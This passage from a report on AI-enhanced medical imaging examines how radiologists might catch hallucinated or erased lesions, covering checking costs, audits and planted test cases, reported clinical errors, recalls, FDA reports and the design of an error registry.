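The prevalence effect could be stronger for enhancement errors than for cancers in breast screening. Serious enhancement errors could easily be rarer than breast cancer, which affects three or four in every 1,000 women screened. Radiologists are also trained to find cancer on mammograms, while hardly anyone has practice at finding tissue that a denoiser has altered. However, a good original could weaken the effect, because an erased lesion may be obvious once both images are on the screen. The rarity of errors would then mainly affect whether the radiologist opens the original at all.

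Complacency is the human-factors term for the tendency to check a reliable machine less when other work competes for attention. The term fits well for radiologists who read enhanced images, because their main job is diagnosis and checking the software is an extra task. But *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out a difference from older laboratory studies of vigilance, in which people watch for signals that appear briefly and vanish. A scan stays on the screen until the reader moves on, so a radiologist who misses an error usually could have looked longer.

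A closer parallel within medicine is the screening of cell samples for cancer. *The Impact of Speed and Bias on the Cognitive Processes of Experts* (2017) describes how cytotechnologists, who do this screening, trade accuracy for speed even when an automated system helps them. According to the paper, AI is likely to increase workloads in medical imaging generally, because employers will want the extra productivity. People would then have less time to check the software while depending on it more.

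### What it would cost to check every scan

The following budget is an illustration, and all four inputs are assumptions.

| Input | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Examinations per radiologist per day | 25 |
| AI-processed series per examination | 5 |
| Time to compare one series with its original | 1 minute |
| Serious AI errors | 1 per 1,000 examinations |

The comparisons would take 25 × 5 × 1 = 125 minutes a day, about a quarter of an eight-hour shift. A perfect checker would find a serious error once every 1,000 ÷ 25 = 40 working days.

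But a radiologist with the 30% catch rate from the invented example in the first section would notice an error about once every 133 working days and miss two or three others in between. If she also wrongly suspected 1% of the correct examinations, she would have about ten false alarms for every real error, caught or missed.

The next table varies the error rate and the time per comparison. It keeps the other two inputs the same and assumes a perfect checker.

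| Serious errors (assumed) | Working days between errors | Hours of checking per error, at 1 minute per series | Hours of checking per error, at 15 seconds per series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 examinations | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 40 | 83 | 21 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 400 | 833 | 208 |

Spending eight hours to find one serious error may well be worthwhile, but few departments would spend 833 hours. The error rate matters far more than the reading speed, and hospitals know less about it than about any of the other numbers. If a product makes errors as often as AiMIFY did in its tests, it would make little sense to leave any scan unchecked.

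The one-minute figure is a guess. In a related study, *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection* (2025), two radiologists looked for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries, with and without AI marks. The junior reader's median time rose from 107 to 122 seconds with AI, and the senior reader's from 89 to 103. An extra 15 seconds per examination is only about six minutes over 25 examinations. But looking at a few marks is much less work than comparing five pairs of series, so checking an enhanced scan probably adds more time than that.

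Twenty-five examinations isn't a heavy load either. Ivanovic and colleagues recommend limiting shifts to between 19 and 26. They also cite a 2012 British guideline that allows up to six CT or MRI examinations an hour, or ten minutes each. Adding five minutes of comparison to each would reduce that to four an hour. A department would then need 50% more radiologists to read as many scans, or would have to accept a longer queue. The Royal College of Radiologists wants to integrate image-analysis AI without adding to radiologists' work, which is hard to reconcile with this extra time.

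Radiologists may rarely open the original scan, even where the archive stores it. CT and MRI scans already come with several versions of the same images, and radiologists seem to ignore many of them unless they have a particular problem to solve.

### Checking only some of the scans

A department that can't check every scan could check a random sample, or use software to choose the scans most likely to contain an error. The table compares these options for a department with 10,000 examinations a year, if each check takes five minutes. Its assumptions are that 10 serious errors occur a year, six of them in the 5% of examinations the software selects, and that the person checking notices half of the errors in the scans she checks.

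| | Examinations checked | Hours of checking per year | Serious errors in the checked scans | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every examination | 10,000 | 833 | 10 | 5 |
| Random 5% | 500 | 42 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 5% chosen by software | 500 | 42 | 6 | 3 |

Full checking misses errors that the person overlooks and errors that can't be detected from the original scan, such as a lesion that the fast scan never recorded. The other two methods miss these too, along with every error in the scans that nobody checks.

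A random audit protects almost no individual patient, because 95% of the scans go unchecked. It is meant to estimate how often the software makes errors, but 500 examinations is a small sample for that. Even if a perfect auditor found no errors, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%, six times the assumed rate. An audit is much better at detecting a sudden deterioration. If a software update raised the error rate to 2%, a perfect auditor would have a 95% chance of finding at least one error in the first 150 scans checked. The Royal College of Radiologists calls this kind of monitoring essential for image-analysis AI, because a new version or gradual drift can change the software's performance.

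The neuroradiology department that Ivanovic and colleagues studied already had its radiologists review three randomly chosen earlier examinations at the start of each clinical shift. It also reviewed every amended report. With these two methods, the department found 2.36 errors per 1,000 examinations. Ivanovic and colleagues give the rate of major errors in radiology as 2% to 6%, or 20 to 60 per 1,000. The definitions may differ, but the researchers acknowledge that they found only a fraction of the errors. An audit of enhanced images would also have to compare them with their originals, which this department had no reason to do.

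Targeted checking looks best in the table, but only because of the assumption that the software can find six errors in 10. No one has shown that any tool can do this on patients' fast scans. *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (2026) lists five approaches to finding hallucinations:

- estimating the software's uncertainty
- analysing which parts of the image the network relied on
- comparing reconstructions, as sFRC does
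- checking the image against another type of scan
- testing the software on benchmark images

The review's figures, however, come mainly from a different task, finding nodules on chest X-rays with AI. The AI's false-positive rates ranged from 5.8% to 27.6% before radiologists reviewed its output and from 2.4% to 12.6% afterwards, so many errors remained. These errors were visible marks on ordinary X-rays, so the figures are of little use for estimating how often radiologists would catch false tissue in an enhanced scan.

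sFRC can't run on a fast scan without a full-quality reference, and a check against the raw data can miss an erased lesion. Iagaru and colleagues demonstrated this by pasting details from one person's brain MRI into another's, choosing combinations that left the simulated measurements almost unchanged. When they reconstructed the altered scan with a neural network, the image looked like the brain without the added detail. If the detail had been a real lesion, the network would have erased it, and a check against the raw data wouldn't have selected that scan for review.

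Ordinary quality scores are no better as a filter. The scans with false vessels that Muckley and colleagues described had high similarity scores, so a filter that flagged low scores would have missed them. Mai and colleagues found no brain MRI study, at any acceleration factor, that reported whether a quality score ranks images in the same order as human readers. They may have missed some studies, but a hospital would need such evidence before using a score to decide which scans a person checks.

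Targeted checking could help checkers find errors more often, which may make them search more thoroughly, as Wolfe's volunteers did. In the example, six of the 500 selected scans (1.2%) contain a serious error, compared with 0.1% of all scans. However, radiologists may assume that an unselected scan is safe, just as they can take the absence of an AI mark to mean that there is no disease. In the example, four of the 10 serious errors would be in the unselected scans.

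A department could also use simple rules, rather than another AI, to choose which scans to check. It could check those with the highest acceleration, those of patients whose anatomy differs from the training data, and those where one small lesion would change the treatment. It would still need to check a sample of the remaining scans to find out what its rules miss.

### Planted test cases

Evans and colleagues showed that a hospital can plant test cases in its normal work without its radiologists noticing. They gave old mammograms fictitious names and histories and kept the results out of the official records. If a radiologist tried to file a final abnormal report, the system flagged the case as a test. None of the 14 radiologists reported recognising a planted case before it was flagged. The setup was laborious, but the researchers suggest that hospitals could routinely assess their readers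 this way.

A hospital could plant errors in old examinations by adding or erasing a lesion in the enhanced series and leaving the original series unchanged. With 50 such cases, it could estimate a catch rate of around half to within about 14 percentage points. If real errors occurred once per 1,000 examinations, collecting 50 of them would take 50,000 examinations, and the hospital would also need a way to find the errors that nobody noticed.

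Planted cases can also keep people searching, though the evidence that they make people search better is mixed. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues with simulated airport X-rays. Volunteers looked through 1,000 images, 2% of which had a target. Occasionally they got a burst of 40 images, half of which had a target, and the researchers told them whether they had answered correctly. The bursts stopped them from missing more of the rare targets, but false alarms increased. In two later studies, with professional baggage screeners and people who read cell samples, bursts also improved the ability to tell targets from other things. The benefit lasts only a few dozen images.

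Chen and Howe tested planting targets more regularly. Their volunteers, who weren't radiologists, searched noisy backgrounds for a letter T or, in another experiment, a fuzzy disc that resembled a tumour. Real targets appeared in 4% of the images. In one condition, two people searched every image and a third settled disagreements, as in Australian breast screening. In the other, one person searched each image, and the researchers used the time saved to add planted targets, which raised the share of images with a target to 44%.

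With planted targets, people searching for the letter spent an average of 22.8 seconds on an image before deciding it was empty, compared with 13.5 seconds without them. They found more real targets but also raised more false alarms. Chen and Howe found no convincing evidence that planted targets made people better at telling real targets from false alarms, and don't recommend a clinical trial of the method.

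Planting test cases at the same rate would be impractical for checking enhanced scans. A radiologist with 25 real examinations a day would need about 20 planted ones to bring the share with an error to 44%. Chen and Howe made room for their test cases by giving up the second reader, but most departments don't have one. A short set of test cases at the start of a shift would take less time, but its effect would probably wear off before the end of the day.

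The choice of planted errors matters too. Chen and Howe cite results showing that frequent decoys help people find a rare target only if both belong to the same category. When volunteers were looking for any kind of tool, frequently seeing one tool helped them find a rarer one. But frequently seeing water bottles didn't help them find a rare gun. Planting only false lesions might therefore help radiologists notice what AI adds to a scan but not what it removes.

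## Errors reported from clinical use

A hospital that doesn't plant test errors learns about real ones only when somebody notices them. A few of these errors are described in medical journals, reports to regulators or product recalls. These accounts show that images from commercial software can mislead doctors about what is in a patient's body, but not how often this happens. Many also leave out who noticed the error and whether it affected the patient.

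### A healthy hip that looked damaged

The false cartilage damage that FDA staff cited (see the first section) comes from a case at the university hospital in Bern. *Deep Learning Reconstruction of Accelerated MRI* (Bosbach, Merdes and colleagues, 2024) describes a 30-year-old man whom an orthopaedic surgeon had referred for pain in his right hip. The hospital injected contrast agent into the joint and scanned it twice in the same examination with the same type of sequence. One scan was conventional, and the other was faster and used Siemens' Deep Resolve Boost to reconstruct the images.

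The conventional images showed an intact joint. The AI images showed what looked like cartilage peeling away from the head of the thigh bone, as well as a diffuse cartilage defect. Bosbach and colleagues treated the conventional images as correct and concluded that the software had added both findings. They don't say who first noticed the difference, or whether anyone had doubted the AI images before comparing them. They report no harm to the patient and include no response from Siemens.

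Whoever noticed had a much better original than most hospitals would, but the two scans differed in more than the AI:

| | Conventional scan | AI scan |
|---|---|---|
| Scan time | 3 min 3 s | 2 min 3 s |
| Repeats averaged | 2 | 1 |
| Acceleration from using several receiver coils | 2x | 3x |
| Acquired pixel size | 0.44 × 0.63 mm | 0.24 × 0.27 mm |

Each pixel of the AI scan covered less than a quarter of the area, and so received less than a quarter of the signal. The software therefore had to produce a much sharper image from a shorter scan, which probably made an error more likely. The finer scan may also have shown real damage that the coarser one blurred. A surgeon could have settled this by looking into the joint with a camera, but Bosbach and colleagues don't mention that anyone did. Their explanation still seems more likely, because a diffuse defect ought to be visible on the coarser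 images too.

Radiologists often doubt that a structure is real if it appears on only one slice. That check would not have caught this error, because the false damage appeared on at least 11 consecutive images.

### Lesions that came and went

Other examples from commercial MRI acceleration compare scans from different days. In one patient, probable micrometastases (tiny tumours that had spread to the brain) were visible on a conventional scan, seemed to have disappeared on an AI-accelerated follow-up, and were visible again on the next conventional scan. Radiologists checked that small differences in slice position didn't explain this. A doctor who saw only the first two scans could have concluded that the tumours had gone.

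Another patient had several small lesions in the brain's white matter. The conventional sequence took 3 minutes and 38 seconds, and the AI version took 45 seconds. The lesions were still present on the AI images, but some were faint enough for a reader to miss.

In a third patient, an accelerated scan of the lower spine showed an uneven signal inside the spinal canal that could have been mistaken for a tumour. A conventional scan several days later looked normal. The AI may not have caused the uneven signal, because changing a sequence's timing to make it faster can also change how spinal fluid looks. Either cause could lead a doctor to suspect a tumour, but a hospital would need to know which one was responsible to fix the problem.

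The published images of these three patients come without any account of who noticed the problem or whether it affected treatment.

### Nuclear medicine in the laboratory and in the clinic

*On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging* (Xia, Bayerlein and colleagues, 2026), the DREAM report cited in the first section, gives examples of errors in AI-generated PET images. A network for denoising PET images created false lesions. Another program, which corrected PET images for the body's absorption of radiation without the usual CT scan, produced a false abnormality in the brain. A third predicted a PET image from an MRI scan and overstated glucose uptake in a region that doctors examine for signs of Alzheimer's disease.

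These examples come from published research on AI methods. They show what such software can do, but they aren't reports of errors in routine care.

A hospital in Luxembourg that adopted SubtlePET, a commercial denoiser, is more typical of routine use. Zhang-Yin, Dragusin and colleagues (2025) report in *Implantation of an Artificial Intelligence Denoising Algorithm Using SubtlePET™ with Various Radiotracers* that the hospital shortened its scans by 25% and injected less tracer. For slimmer patients receiving the most common tracer, the average dose fell by 41%. The hospital could scan about five more patients a day, and its technologists were exposed to less radiation.

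The study covers 3,946 examinations, about 2,100 of which used the software, but the researchers assessed image quality in only 58. They rated all the AI images interpretable, compared with 65% of the conventional ones, and concluded that lesions were at least as easy to detect in the AI images.

This is weaker evidence of safety than you would expect from a study of this size. The methods section doesn't name an independent reference standard for the lesions, and the unprocessed images can't serve as one because they come from the same reduced dose. Even if a perfect check of 58 patients had found no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 5%, or about 100 of the 2,100 patients.

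### Reports to the FDA

The FDA collects reports of malfunctions and injuries involving medical devices. Reuters examined these reports and found at least 1,401 from 2021 to October 2025 about products on the FDA's list of AI devices (*As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, Tuoi Tre News, 2026). At least 115 of them, or about 8%, mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. The list includes devices such as heart monitors and surgical navigation systems, so these totals aren't a count of errors in medical images.

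One report concerned automatic labelling. Sonio Detect is software for fetal ultrasound that recognises standard views, labels the anatomy in them and checks their quality, according to Healio (2023). In June 2025, someone reported to the FDA that its algorithm "wrongly labels fetal structures and associates them with the wrong body parts". (A pull quote in the article dates this to June 2022, but the FDA didn't clear the software until August 2023.)

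The quoted complaint doesn't identify the structures, the number of scans affected, who noticed, or how they established the correct labels. Reuters found no claim in the report that a patient had been harmed. Samsung Medison, which owns Sonio, replied that the report didn't indicate a safety issue and that the FDA hadn't asked Sonio to take any action.

The complaint may describe a real fault, but it doesn't prove one. The company's reply doesn't prove that the labels were correct either, because software can mislabel a structure without the regulator taking action. The FDA cleared Sonio Detect as an aid for use while someone acquires and interprets the images, so a sonographer may see a wrong label while the patient is still there and can move the probe to check it.

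The FDA warns that device reports often lack detail and can't establish blame on their own, and that it sometimes receives several for one incident. These limits matter for the investigation's most serious example, TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery. TruDi had been on sale for about three years when its maker added AI. By then, the FDA had received eight reports of malfunctions or injuries. It has since received at least 100, including reports of at least 10 injured people. Two patients who had strokes have sued.

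This is a large increase, but the reports don't show how many operations used TruDi before and after the change. If surgeons used it much more often afterward, reports could have risen even if the risk per operation stayed the same. Publicity can also encourage people to report problems. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the product, says the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence links it or its AI to the injuries. Reuters could not verify the claims in the lawsuits.

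Investigating the reports also takes staff. Former and current FDA employees told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one of the agency's imaging divisions had been laid off or had left since early 2025. Delfino and several of her co-authors work in that division. A government spokesperson said that the FDA still applies the same rigorous standards and continues to recruit AI experts.

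### What recalls add

A recall is stronger evidence of a fault than a single complaint, because a company or regulator has decided that the product needs correcting or removing. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) analyses US recalls of AI devices. According to MedTech Dive, it covered 950 devices authorized up to November 2024, of which 60 were linked to 182 recalls. Diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization.

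Those 182 recalls may represent fewer than 182 separate faults. The researchers counted each pairing of a recall number with a device, so a fault that affects several products can appear several times. A "diagnostic or measurement error" could be a miscalculated volume or a missed abnormality, and doesn't necessarily involve a false structure in an image.

The analysis also found that devices without clinical validation were more likely to be recalled. That is a good reason to ask for validation, but it doesn't prove that validation would have prevented the recalls, because validated devices may differ from the others in purpose, complexity or number of users.

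Recalls are also a poor way to find occasional hallucinations. Users may soon notice a pattern if software gives every patient the wrong measurement after an update. But if it erases one small lesion in several thousand scans, each hospital may see a single unexplained discrepancy or nothing at all.

### Are hallucinations rare?

Some neuroradiologists think hallucinations are probably rare at the acceleration factors recommended for clinical use, though they acknowledge that this has hardly been studied. They point out that commercial MRI software typically works at 2x to 4x, while the most severe losses have appeared at much higher acceleration. In one series of brain images, disease disappeared mainly above 24x. They also note that compressed sensing, an earlier way to reconstruct incomplete MRI data, raised similar concerns when it was new and is now routine.

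Scanning at a lower acceleration collects more data and leaves less for the software to fill in, but the acceleration factor alone doesn't determine the risk. The Bern scan used a factor of 3, within the usual range, but with fewer repeats and much smaller pixels. A small, faint lesion can also disappear at a much lower acceleration than a large tumour. In a simulation by FDA staff, the lesion disappeared at 8x, well below 24x.

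The comparison with compressed sensing is less convincing. The widespread use of compressed sensing shows that radiologists found it acceptable, but not that they noticed all its errors. AI also adds anatomy learned from its training data, which compressed sensing doesn't.

Radiologists can recognise crude hallucinations because they look anatomically impossible or appear on only one slice or sequence. Hallucinations that look normal and continue from slice to slice, as in the Bern case, are more worrying, and so are missing lesions.

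The published studies don't establish the hallucination rate either. A collection of 93 studies on certified commercial MRI acceleration tools, compiled with the vendors' help, included 12,177 patients. If researchers had checked every patient's images perfectly against a good original and found no hallucinations, the true rate would probably be below about 1 in 4,000. But only 27 of the studies clearly included a dedicated analysis of small lesions, and another 37 were unclear on this. Most of the studies measured image quality, and 16 only simulated the faster scan.

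Commercial software therefore probably rarely adds false large features or erases real ones at ordinary settings. There is much less evidence about small lesions, where errors are hardest to notice.

### Why reports can't give an error rate

The number of reports about a product depends on four things:

$$\text{reports} = N \times e \times c \times s$$

$N$ is the number of examinations, $e$ is the share with an AI error, $c$ is the catch rate, and $s$ is the share of noticed errors that someone reports. For most products, the public can see only the number of reports. The table uses invented figures to show how three different situations could each lead to 10 reports.

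| Examinations | Error rate | Errors | Noticed | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 10 (10% of those noticed) |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 20 | 20 (100%) | 10 (50% of those noticed) |
| 10,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 50 (50%) | 10 (20% of those noticed) |

The error rate in the first row is 100 times the rate in the last. Knowing the number of examinations would help explain the differences, but only partly, because the first two rows have the same number and their rates still differ by a factor of 50.

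A hospital can become safer and report more errors when it starts comparing enhanced images with their originals, because it catches errors that it used to miss. A hospital that never compares them may report no errors and appear to have better software.

### What a registry would need to record

Xia and colleagues want hospitals to document hallucinations found in clinical use and report them to the bodies that monitor devices after sale. They note that US radiology departments aren't required to monitor AI performance continuously. The American College of Radiology has started Assess-AI, a programme that aims in the long term to influence legislation on monitoring.

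Xia and colleagues suggest marking errors with a box around the suspicious area, a severity score and a short description. That would work well for an added lesion. But they define hallucinations as additions only, and call the omission of a real lesion an "illusion". A registry that used their definition without a separate category for omissions would leave out the vanished micrometastases.

For each suspected error, a useful registry would record:

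- the software's name, version and settings, and how the scan was acquired
- whether the software added, removed, faded or mislabelled something, and where
- who noticed, at what stage, and whether they already suspected an error
- what they compared the image with, and whether surgery, another scan or later follow-up confirmed the error
- whether the error reached the radiology report or changed the patient's treatment
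- the manufacturer's explanation

The hospital should save both versions of the images and, where possible, the raw data before the scanner deletes it. Bosbach and colleagues published both image series, so other radiologists can examine them and disagree.

A registry also needs information about examinations where nobody suspected an error. Scanners and archives could automatically count the examinations each software version processes. Hospitals would also have to check a random sample of these against the best available originals, because the registry would otherwise contain only the errors that somebody happened to notice. They would have to record every check, including those that found no error.

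If two people check the same sample independently, comparing their results could give a rough estimate of how many errors both missed. Suppose one finds 12 errors and the other finds 10, with six on both lists, so that together they find 16. The second person found half of the first person's 12 errors. If she also found half of all the errors, her 10 would imply a total of 20, leaving an estimated four that both missed.

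This calculation assumes that one person is no more likely to find an error if the other found it. If some errors are obvious and others look like normal anatomy, both people will tend to find the obvious ones and miss the rest, so the estimate will be too low.
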